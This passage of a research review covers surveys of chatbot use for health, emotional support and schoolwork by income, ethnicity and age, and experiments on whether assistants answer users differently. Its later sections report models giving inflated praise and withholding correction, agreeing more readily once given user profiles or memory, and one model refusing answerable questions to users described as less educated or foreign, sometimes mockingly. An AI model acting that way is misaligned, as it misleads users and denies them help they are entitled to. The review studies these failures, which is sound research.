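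HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports on a larger survey, conducted by West Health and Gallup in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, while 14% said they were unable to. Many others had reasons unrelated to money. PBS reports that about four in ten wanted help outside business hours and roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider.

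### Why health use still rises with income

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that higher-income adults are more likely to use chatbots for health, the opposite of what one might expect if poorer people turn to AI because they can't afford a doctor. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 34% had ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. The share was 28% in the lower income tier, 33% in the middle and 48% in the upper. It also rose with education, from 23% among those with a high-school education or less to 44% among graduates.

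Most of this gradient reflects who uses chatbots at all, since poorer chatbot users are almost as likely as richer ones to ask about health. Dividing each tier's June figure by its overall chatbot use in February gives the share of chatbot users who use them for health, which is about 68% in the lower tier, 67% in the middle and 73% in the upper.

Pew's list of reasons also favours people who already have doctors. It includes learning more about a doctor's diagnosis (22% of adults) and understanding lab results (20%), which someone who hasn't seen a doctor in three years won't have. The list also covers deciding whether to see a doctor, but it has no item on depression, stress or loneliness, and KFF found its largest gaps in mental health.

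KFF's figures on cost are shares of people who use chatbots for health, while Pew's are shares of everyone in an income tier. The two can be combined roughly. If 28% of poorer adults use a chatbot for health and 32% of those users cite cost as a major reason, about 9% of all poorer adults use one largely because of cost. Neither survey gives the share of upper-tier health users who cite cost, but if it were only 10%, that would be about 5% of all upper-tier adults. Poorer people would then be nearly twice as likely to use a chatbot because they couldn't afford care, despite being far less likely to use one for health overall.

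### The argument from access

For somebody with no therapist, the relevant alternative to a chatbot is whatever they would do without it. A chatbot could be much worse than a good therapist and still be better than lying awake with nobody to talk to. On this view, heavy use by uninsured people is a sign that chatbots are meeting a need, and restricting them would take help away from those with the least.

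In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues surveyed 73 people online, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for mental health, sexual health and relationships, and analysed their written explanations. Some LGBTQ+ participants had nobody else to ask, or nobody who would understand. A lesbian participant in a rural, religious area expected better information from a chatbot than from the people around her. Others couldn't afford professional care. One used AI because it was free, but wrote, "I'd rather an actual therapist in all cases."

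The study doesn't show that LGBTQ+ people rely more on chatbots. Averaged over 15 situations, LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used one, although the comparison group had only 13 people and the uncertainty range just includes zero. Some distrusted the companies with their data, and one transgender man worried about leaving a record the government might find. The participants were paid members of an online research platform, from 17 countries, so their answers illustrate reasons for using chatbots but can't show how common those reasons are.

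Without a chatbot, people may also turn to social media for health information. In a separate poll in May 2026, KFF found that 40% of adults with incomes of $40,000 or less did so at least monthly, a larger share than among richer adults. A chatbot that replaces advice from strangers on TikTok might help even someone who never sees a doctor. Experiments are needed to test whether lay people make better health decisions with a chatbot.

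Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt lonely people who use them for support, while 19% think they do more to help. Among adults under 30, the age group most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, 49% think they hurt and 23% think they help. The one in five adults under 30 who seek this support could mostly be among the 23%, so these figures don't show that young people use something they believe is bad for them.

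### When nobody else checks the answer

The main objection to the access argument is that people without other help also have nobody to correct a bad answer. Both can be true, because the same people can have the most to gain and the most to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people with doctors and 100 without ask a chatbot about a worrying symptom, and ten in each group get a dangerous answer. Doctors catch eight of the ten errors in the first group, so two people are harmed, compared with all ten in the second. But the good answers also lead five people in the first group and 30 in the second to treatment they would have missed. If a harm and a benefit count equally, the chatbot does far more good among people without doctors. If each harm is four times as bad as each benefit is good, both groups are worse off, especially the people without doctors. The answer therefore depends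 on how often the chatbot is wrong, how bad its errors are and what people would have done without it.

Hobbs and colleagues report that participants who valued agreeable, validating answers often lacked supportive people in their lives. Other participants complained that a chatbot never questions its user's behaviour. A friend who says "you were wrong to shout at him" can offer some of the disagreement that a sycophantic chatbot doesn't. Someone without such a friend may both enjoy the flattery more and hear less to counter it. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure it, since it didn't track what happened to participants.

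People could also catch errors themselves. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults felt confident that they could tell true from false health information from AI. Confidence was higher among graduates and people with incomes of $90,000 or more. Confident people aren't necessarily better at spotting mistakes, and they may check less. But the poll provides no evidence that poorer users make up for the lack of a doctor by spotting more mistakes.

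The argument that chatbots widen access to care is strongest for people who couldn't have seen a provider, and weaker when a chatbot replaces care that a person could have had. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, estimate from the West Health and Gallup survey that about 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. Some of them probably avoided an unnecessary visit for a cold, and others may have missed something serious, but the estimate doesn't separate the two groups.

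Even people who see a professional may have no one checking what a chatbot tells them. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users told AI things they wouldn't tell other people. One respondent with bipolar disorder described telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hiding them from a therapist, for fear of being forced into hospital. A survey that measured only access to care would count this person as having help.

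## Surveys of teenagers and children

Pollsters usually have to reach under-18s through a parent. The most detailed American survey of teenagers is Pew's, which questioned 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 online in September and October 2025. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, report that 64% of US teenagers ever use a chatbot and about three in ten use one daily. Both shares are higher than those Pew found among adults a few months later.

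### Use by ethnicity and income

| Group | Teenagers surveyed | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teenagers | 1,458 | 64% | 28% | ±3.3 |
| White | 536 | 58% | 22% | ±4.9 |
| Black | 279 | 69% | 35% | ±7.8 |
| Hispanic | 492 | 68% | 33% | ±6.1 |
| Household income under $30,000 | 300 | 56% | – | ±7.9 |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 431 | 60% | – | ±5.9 |
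| $75,000 or more | 727 | 66% | – | ±4.2 |

Black and Hispanic teenagers are about one and a half times as likely as White teenagers to use a chatbot daily. Among adults, the gap in daily use between Black and White people was small enough to be due to chance. Pew surveyed too few Asian teenagers to report on them separately, so it isn't clear whether they are the heaviest users, as Asian adults are.

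Teenagers' chatbot use rises with household income, but apparently less steeply than adults' use does. The gap between the richest and poorest groups of teenagers is 10 percentage points, compared with 25 between the upper and lower income tiers of adults. The comparison is rough because Pew drew the income lines differently in the two surveys and the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about nine points. Pew didn't publish daily use by income.

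Income can't explain why Black and Hispanic teenagers use chatbots more than White teenagers. Their families have lower incomes on average, which should, if anything, reduce their use. Dataconomy reports that Faverio told TechCrunch it was "tough to speculate about the reasons", but that the pattern matched other differences in teenagers' use of technology. In the same survey, 55% of Black teenagers and 52% of Hispanic teenagers said they were online almost constantly, compared with 27% of White teenagers. Some of the gap in chatbot use may come from more time online generally.

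### Which chatbots poorer teenagers use

| Share who ever use it | Income under $30,000 | $30,000 to $74,999 | $75,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% | 53% | 62% |
| Gemini | 19% | 25% | 23% |
| Meta AI | 23% | 25% | 18% |
| Copilot | 13% | 13% | 15% |
| Character.AI | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude | 2% | 5% | 2% |

ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot among teenagers at every income level, but poorer teenagers are about twice as likely as richer ones to use the companion app Character.AI. Among teenagers who use any chatbot, about 27% of those in the poorest households use Character.AI, compared with 11% in the richest. Pew's result is much more reliable than Epoch AI's similar finding among adults because Pew compared teenagers of similar age, with about 730 from households on each side of $75,000 in income.

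Character.AI announced in late October 2025, after the survey had closed, that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Its share among poorer teenagers has probably fallen since.

### Who seeks emotional support

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, used the same survey to look at what teenagers do with chatbots.

| Ever used a chatbot for | All | White | Black | Hispanic |
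|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with schoolwork | 54% | 49% | 60% | 62% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| News | 19% | 15% | 29% | 20% |
| Casual conversation | 16% | 14% | 22% | 18% |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% | 8% | 21% | 13% |

Black teenagers are more than twice as likely as White teenagers to have sought emotional support from a chatbot. Most of this gap remains after accounting for Black teenagers' higher overall chatbot use. About 30% of Black teenagers who use chatbots have done so for emotional support, compared with 19% of Hispanic and 14% of White teenage users. The corresponding shares among Black and White adults were 31% and 15%, so the gap is not limited to teenagers.

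The figure of 21% comes from only 279 Black teenagers. Pew's margin of ±7.8 points for this group applies to percentages near 50%, and the margin shrinks for percentages further from 50%. For 21%, it is 7.8 × √(0.21 × 0.79) ÷ 0.5, or about 6.4 points, so the true share is probably between 15% and 27%. The gap with White teenagers is 13 points, plus or minus seven by the same method, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap with Hispanic teenagers is eight points, plus or minus nearly eight, so it is much less certain.

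In this survey, 12% of teenagers reported using chatbots for emotional support, compared with 20% of adults under 30 in Pew's survey the following February. Some teenagers may not have reported such use, because they took part through a parent who belonged to a survey panel, and 58% of parents would object to their teenager seeking emotional support from a chatbot. Another 18% would be comfortable with it, rising to 30% among parents with household incomes under $30,000. Parents' comfort doesn't show whether their children use chatbots this way, and Pew hasn't published teenagers' use for emotional support by income.

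Pew's survey also misses some of the teenagers who may most need support. Of the 2,067 eligible parents, 449 didn't give Ipsos, which ran the survey, permission to contact their teenager. Those parents could easily include some whose child is in crisis. The sample also leaves out teenagers who don't live with their parents, such as those in foster care or living on their own.

Pew found that boys and girls use chatbots at similar rates and generally for the same tasks. In late 2025, the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed nearly 2,850 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France. The lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* identifies boys and daily users as needing support because they use AI in more personal, social and emotional ways. The full report (Digital Wellness Lab, 2026) describes Brazilian teenagers as the most frequent and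 positive users and French teenagers as the most sceptical, so a pattern across the three countries combined may not hold in the United States.

### Why other surveys give higher figures

A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, found far more use of AI companions than Pew did. According to HomeWord, about three in four of the survey's 1,060 American respondents aged 13 to 17 had used one. Common Sense defined a companion as a tool designed to take on a persona, unlike a general assistant such as ChatGPT. But Pew later found that only 64% of teenagers used any chatbot and 9% used Character.AI, so many of Common Sense's respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots as companions.

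The Express Tribune (2025) reports that a third of the companion users in that survey had discussed serious matters with an AI companion instead of a person. That is about a quarter of all the teenagers surveyed, twice the share who told Pew they had sought emotional support. About a third of users had also felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though not often. Discomfort is fairly mild, and a survey can't measure the worst outcomes, such as the deaths of teenagers whose families have sued chatbot companies.

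OnSide, a British youth charity, surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 and found that two in five turn to AI for advice, company or support, according to Gizmodo's *An Alarming Number of Teens Say They Turn To AI For Company*. Advice could include minor questions, such as which shoes to buy. One in five of those who turn to AI for these purposes found talking to it easier than talking to a real person. They make up about 8% of everyone surveyed, which is probably a better indication of how many rely on AI for comfort.

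BACP, a professional body for British therapists, asked people aged 16 to 24 whether they had used AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health. Almost half (46%) had, including 31% who had used it instead of talking to a friend and 20% who had used it instead of a therapist. This question comes closer to measuring withdrawal from people, but someone who couldn't get a therapist might still say they had used AI instead of one, even though it may not have replaced any human contact.

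### Companionship and loneliness in 16 countries

In the largest study of young people's use of AI companions, the polling organisation Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. The results therefore combine teenagers with young adults. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults in that survey had an AI companion, and most of these found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives.

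Gallup's percentages are less reliable than the size of the sample suggests. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) notes that Gallup used random sampling and face-to-face interviews in only two countries. In the other 14, it used online surveys without random sampling. Such surveys can include too many people who spend a lot of time online, and a larger sample doesn't remove that bias.

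People who used AI as a companion were lonelier than those who didn't. A single survey can't show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first, and something else may cause both.

Trouble at home is one plausible cause of both loneliness and AI companion use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 young people have serious trouble at home. Of these, 60% are lonely and 60% use an AI companion. Of the other 700, 15% are lonely and 20% use one. Assume also that within each group, companion use is unrelated to loneliness.

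| Invented case | Companion users | Lonely companion users | Non-users | Lonely non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble at home (300 people) | 180 | 108 | 120 | 72 |
| No trouble at home (700 people) | 140 | 21 | 560 | 84 |
| Everyone | 320 | 129 (40%) | 680 | 156 (23%) |

Companion users would be almost twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, even though companions had no effect on anyone. The difference would disappear if researchers analysed the two groups separately, but they can only separate people by traits they have measured.

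Gallup's other results make common causes likely. Household finances, safety at home and the relationship with a parent or other caregiver were most strongly linked to how young people rated their lives. After adjustment for other factors, those doing well on all three rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those doing badly on all three. Heavy device use in general is another possible common cause. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian article on the study, reports marked loneliness among 42% of the young people most attached to digital devices, compared with 20% of the least attached. Someone who uses their phone in bed every night has more opportunity to try an AI companion, and might be just as lonely without one.

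Young people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for companionship. Gault reports that the researchers couldn't tell whether AI was adding to human relationships or replacing them. A third of young people had used an AI companion and around 93% had a close friend they saw in person, so most of these users can't have replaced their friends entirely, though some could be seeing them less.

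### Richer teenagers use chatbots more, but poorer ones lean on them more for schoolwork

The relationship between income and chatbot use among American teenagers depends on whether Pew measures any use or heavy use for schoolwork.

| Household income | Ever use a chatbot | Do all or most schoolwork with one | Second share divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 56% | 20% | 36% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 60% | 15% | 25% |
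| $75,000 or more | 66% | 7% | 11% |

Richer teenagers are more likely to use chatbots, but the poorest teenagers are almost three times as likely as the richest to do all or most of their schoolwork with one. The gap in heavy schoolwork use is 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven, so it is more certain than the gap in overall chatbot use. The difference between the two lower income groups could be due to chance.

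The poorest teenagers appear more exposed to over-reliance than the richest, although fewer of them use chatbots. Out of 1,000 teenagers in each group, 560 of the poorest and 660 of the richest use chatbots, but about 200 of the poorest and 70 of the richest do most of their schoolwork with them. If heavy schoolwork use were equally harmful to everyone who did it, the poorest group would bear nearly three times as much harm per person. Counting all chatbot users would instead suggest that the richest group was slightly worse off.

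McClain and colleagues found a similar gap by ethnicity, with 18% of Black, 16% of Hispanic and 6% of White teenagers doing all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots. Lower incomes probably account for some of this gap. For income alone to explain the 18% rate, at least 60% of Black teenagers would have to live in households earning under $30,000, but far fewer do. However, the 18% estimate could be several points too high, so income might still explain most of the gap.

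### Does heavy schoolwork use amount to harm?

Teenagers who tell Pew that they did most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help are not necessarily over-reliant on it. One whose parents can't explain algebra and can't afford a tutor might ask the chatbot to go through each step, and learn more than they would alone. Another might paste in the questions and copy out the answers.

The groups that use chatbots most for schoolwork also rate them as more helpful. The last row below is a calculation from Pew's figures.

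| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot for schoolwork | 49% | 60% | 62% |
| Found it extremely or very helpful | 22% | 38% | 32% |
| Found it extremely or very helpful, as a share of schoolwork users | 45% | 63% | 52% |

Among teenagers who use chatbots for schoolwork, Black teenagers are more likely than White teenagers to find them very helpful. This is some evidence against treating Black teenagers' heavier use as harm, since they may be getting more out of it. Pew's published ratings alone don't establish this difference, because they are shares of all teenagers and would differ between groups even if all schoolwork users were equally satisfied.

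Students' ratings of how helpful chatbots are give only weak evidence about learning, because McClain and colleagues asked how helpful chatbots had been "for completing your schoolwork". A chatbot that writes a whole essay is extremely helpful for completing it, whether or not the student learns anything. Students who hand over the most work might therefore give the highest ratings. To find out whether they learn less, researchers need trials that later test students without the chatbot.

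Teenagers give mixed accounts of how AI affects their learning. Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry* reports that most teenagers in its three-country survey said chatbots helped them understand material more deeply, while a substantial share, particularly in the United States, felt less creative when using AI. The same student might understand a poem better after asking a chatbot about it but have fewer ideas of their own for the essay. In Pew's survey, the most common worry among teenagers who expected AI to be bad for society was over-reliance and the loss of critical thinking or creativity. About 9% of all teenagers gave this reason, but they were describing AI's effect on society and may not have noticed a loss in themselves.

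Parents who know how their teenager uses chatbots might catch problems early, but many don't know. In households earning under $30,000, 42% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 56% of teenagers said they did. The gap was similar in households earning $75,000 or more (54% compared with 66%). The poorest parents were less likely than the richest to have talked with their teenager about chatbots (43% compared with 56%), perhaps because fewer of them thought their teenager used one.

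## Tests of whether assistants answer different users differently

Black and Hispanic teenagers are more likely than White teenagers to do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot, so it matters whether chatbots treat their work the same way as White teenagers' work. Surveys can't show this because people ask chatbots about different things. For example, a girl's essay may get more praise than a boy's because it is better.

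Researchers test whether assistants answer different users differently by sending a model the same text, such as an essay or a request for advice, with different information about the writer or none, and comparing the replies. The information can be a plain label ("The student is female"), a first name, a dialect or a record of earlier conversations. Because a model's wording varies between runs even when the input is identical, researchers repeat the comparison over hundreds of texts and look for differences too consistent to be chance.

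### Praise and criticism for the same essay

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, applied this method to 600 persuasive school essays from a public collection, written by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) commented on each essay in the role of an English teacher. Tan and colleagues then added one sentence about the student and had the models comment again.

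Tan and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in two sets of comments. If, to use invented numbers, "great" made up 20 of every 1,000 words written to Black students and 10 of every 1,000 written to White students, its odds of appearing would be about twice as high in the first set. The method takes the logarithm of this ratio so that doubling and halving count equally. Rare words can produce large ratios by chance, so the method also pulls their ratios towards "no difference" and divides each word's result by its uncertainty. The researchers kept the words with statistically significant differences, dropped those that only reflected the essay topics, and listed the 20 strongest that more than one model shared. The table shows some of these words.

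| Student described as | Compared with | Words used more | Words used less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | family, cultural, English, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, empathy | specific, explain, data |
| Having a learning disability | No description | great, let's, easier, simpler | analysis, reasoning, vague |
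| Unmotivated | Motivated | great, love, interesting | clarity, structure, nuanced |
| Learning English | No description | spelling, verb, tense, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Low-achieving | High-achieving | error, unclear, vague | compelling, excellent, potential |

Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism. For example, GPT-4o told a student described as Black that their personal story was powerful, while the models more often told students described as White to leave out the first person and cite evidence. Low achievers got curt corrections and little praise. English learners got comments on their spelling and verb tenses, and fewer on their arguments.

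Ye and colleagues report that researchers have used "sycophancy" to mean both excessive praise and withheld correction. By that definition, the models were more sycophantic to some students than to others who had submitted the same work. Students revising an essay need to know if its argument is weak. A White student who is told that a paragraph lacks evidence can look for some, while a Black student who is told that the same paragraph is powerful may leave it unchanged.

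Tan told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". Human teachers also soften their criticism of some students, sometimes for fear of seeming unfair. The test's wording may also have contributed, because the instructions asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs and the next sentence gave the student's race. A model could easily treat race as a need.

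The size of the effect is harder to judge than its direction. The 20 words typical of feedback to Black students made up about 1% of the feedback when the models had no description of the student, and about 2.9% when the student was labelled "Black". Some of this rise was inevitable, because Tan and colleagues had picked the words from the same feedback. Word counts also don't measure how many useful criticisms a student missed.

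The effects were smaller and less consistent when the models had only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan. Explicit labels often had about ten times as much effect as the real traits of the students who wrote the essays. A teenager who pastes an essay into ChatGPT at home without mentioning race would therefore probably see much less of this bias. Models are more likely to receive labels in software that schools buy, because some education companies hold databases that link pupils' marks to their ethnicity and family income.

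### Users described as less educated or foreign

In an older study, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions correctly. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

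On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. The evidence was weaker on science questions, where Claude did clearly worse for less educated users, Llama showed a borderline drop for those who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's drop could have been chance. Accuracy fell most for users with both traits. Poole-Dayan and colleagues class this as a kind of sycophancy, in which a model endorses a misconception that the user seems likely to hold. They suggest that raters who knew little about a topic may have rewarded answers that confirmed their own mistakes.

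Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it had no biography. GPT-4 and Llama showed no such increase. Claude's refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time, and some of these imitated broken English. In other cases it declined because a question seemed too technical for someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users.

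The biographies make these results hard to apply to real people. Language models wrote most of them, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such portraits tend towards caricature. Few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking a factual question. Newer models had also replaced the three models tested by the time the study appeared in conference proceedings in March 2026.

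A more recent study, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), varies how the request is written instead of using biographies. The researchers used a model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying quality. They scored each translation from 1 to 4 on five aspects of writing, such as vocabulary, organisation and spelling. They then sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Another model graded the replies out of five, using a clean translation to check what the user had wanted.

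Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the request raised the grade by 0.04 to 0.14 points, so moving from worst to best on one aspect would add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.2 points higher. The replies rarely repeated the user's spelling mistakes, but disorganised requests tended to get disorganised replies. This could hurt people who use a chatbot because they struggle to write well in English.

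Some of the loss in quality may be unavoidable. The largest effects came from spelling and punctuation and from content, and a human helper would also do worse with a request whose content is vague. When Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings, better grammar went with slightly worse replies. Their grading model's scores agreed only moderately with those of human graders. The study supports the milder claim that less fluent users get somewhat worse answers, but it doesn't test whether current models still withhold facts from people who seem uneducated.

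### Why labels can mislead

Researchers use labels, names and dialects to signal to a model which group a user belongs to, but these cues produce different results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts were questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer had broken the law, and the user's race had no bearing on the right answer. The researchers signalled race through a label, a first name, African American English or an earlier conversation with a real Black or White user.

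In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one of these signals suggested that Black users got more favourable answers, and another suggested that White users did. A researcher who used only one signal would have reached a different conclusion from the one most signals supported about a third of the time.

Part of the explanation is that models often fail to recognise cues about who the user is. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from a label, about 10% of the time from dialect and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. It did better with names than with conversations but still failed in most cases, which may be why names had so little effect on the essay feedback.

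A model could give different advice to someone who writes in African American English even without recognising their race. OLMo2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet changing the dialect affected its answers more than the other two models' answers. Dialect changes a request's vocabulary and sentence structure, and a prompt's readability affected every model's answers on every topic.

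Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, also found that labels exaggerate differences between groups. They tested seven models for differences by age, gender and ethnicity on eight kinds of task, for a total of 24 comparisons. Significant differences appeared in 20 comparisons when users stated their own group in the message, in nine when the models were given real people's earlier conversations, and in only one when their background instructions included a name. On a task that asked models to judge who was at fault in a personal conflict, the difference between Black and White users reversed when the researchers replaced labels with real conversations.

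These two studies mostly measured yes-or-no answers and salary figures, so they don't show whether assistants also praise some groups more in real conversations. Their results do suggest that the differences in the essay study may not match the size of the bias students ordinarily meet.

### Memory and real conversation histories

Many assistants now keep notes on their users, so a returning user gets answers that depend partly on past conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversation histories to test how such notes affect answers. For two weeks, 38 American college students sent their usual text requests to a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini. They averaged 90 requests each, on subjects from coursework to emotional well-being.

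Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, each ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?". The accounts came from a Reddit forum, where members had judged each writer to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that such replies make people less willing to repair a quarrel. The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile, a short summary of the student drawn from those conversations.

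| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The largest change Jain and colleagues report, written as "+45%", is a rise in percentage points. With a memory profile, the share of replies in which Gemini excuses the user would rise from about three in ten to seven or eight in ten.

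Personal information can't account for all of these changes. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the student's details. Long conversations can also have an effect even when they reveal nothing about the student. When the researchers filled the history with unrelated factual conversations, sycophancy still rose by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

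The students' gender and political views made no significant difference, but with only 38 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. It also didn't analyse ethnicity or income. All the participants were at college, so the study provides no evidence about people with little education.

Students also rated how closely a model's explanations of policy matched their own views. Here, by contrast, giving the model a student's conversation history made no difference on average, but the match was closer when the model could guess the student's politics correctly. A student who had only asked about statistics homework would give the model little evidence of their politics.

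### Warmer replies that don't always give in

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) examined the tone of replies separately from their substance. They gave nine models a short invented description of the user, covering traits such as age, education and personality, and had another model compare the replies with ones written without the description. If the description made no difference, each kind of reply would win half the comparisons.

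The personalised replies were more emotionally validating in about 65% of comparisons and more hedged in about 70%. But they were no more likely to excuse the user in conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used. On open questions about personal problems, they tended to challenge the user's view of the problem more, and accepted it more readily in only 27% of comparisons.

In debates, by contrast, personalised replies were more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons when the user said they strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's argument. In further tests on one model, Qwen3 235B, the user's demographic details alone produced this effect, but neutral text did not. Kelley and Riedl also had a simulated user argue with the model for ten rounds. The model abandoned its position more often when the user argued from personal experience, but not when it was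 only given a description of the user.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the pattern to the role a model takes on. An adviser can use personal details to diagnose what the user is getting wrong, whereas a peer in a debate uses them to find common ground. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Jain and colleagues found much more sycophancy on similar Reddit conflicts. The two studies used mostly different models, and Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction to personalise. Their judge also picked the more accommodating of two replies, while Jain and colleagues' judge checked whether a single reply admitted any fault at all. It is too early to say whether memory generally makes advice more sycophantic.

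### Which users get the most agreement

Agreeing with a user is often right, so a test that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. It tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user.

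Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. All 14 models showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase wasn't caused merely by adding a profile.

The user's attitude to disagreement mattered more than the profile. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. The messages contained different claims, so attitude may not explain the whole gap. But Kelley and Riedl also found that, in their debates, models were more accommodating towards users whose descriptions suggested they wanted validation. People who are reluctant to question themselves may therefore get less help from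 assistants in doing so.

This pattern could start in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human choices between answers, the kind developers use to train assistants. People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often, and this preference was stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. But it was often strongest when agreement was justified, so these data don't show that people generally reward flattery.

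### Do heavier users meet more sycophancy?

Heavier users leave more history, and history made several models more sycophantic. It is therefore reasonable to infer that heavier users meet more sycophancy per answer, as well as getting more answers, but none of these studies tested this directly. Jain and colleagues hypothesise that mirroring would be stronger over a period longer than two weeks. Their participants sent between 14 and 277 requests each, but the analysis didn't compare light users with heavy ones.

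The effect may also not keep growing as people use an assistant more. In the Meta study, a profile's effect on agreement fell by about half when a long conversation about mathematics, science and coding came between the profile and the user's message. A summary of a thousand conversations may be no longer than a summary of twenty. The main difference could be between people whose assistant has some notes on them and people whose assistant has none. If so, a moderate user would soon be affected as much as a heavy one.

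The subject of people's conversations probably matters as well as how much they talk. In the same study, a long technical conversation on its own slightly reduced inappropriate agreement by about 1.5 points, while conversations that revealed something about a person's life raised it by about 2 points. Someone who uses an assistant all day for spreadsheets may therefore get less added flattery than someone who talks to it twice a week about their marriage.

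If so, frequency of use is a poor guide to which groups are most exposed. Groups that turn to chatbots more for emotional support, such as Black adults and adults under 30, would have more of the personal material that seems to increase agreement in their chat histories. This is a further inference, and the effect depends heavily on the product, since GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either real conversations or memory profiles. The invented profiles in the Meta study were also complete and accurate, whereas a commercial assistant's notes may be incomplete or wrong.

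## Experiments on sycophancy and emotional dependence

Whether a more flattering assistant harms its users depends on how they respond to the flattery, which randomised experiments can measure.

### How often assistants endorse what users did

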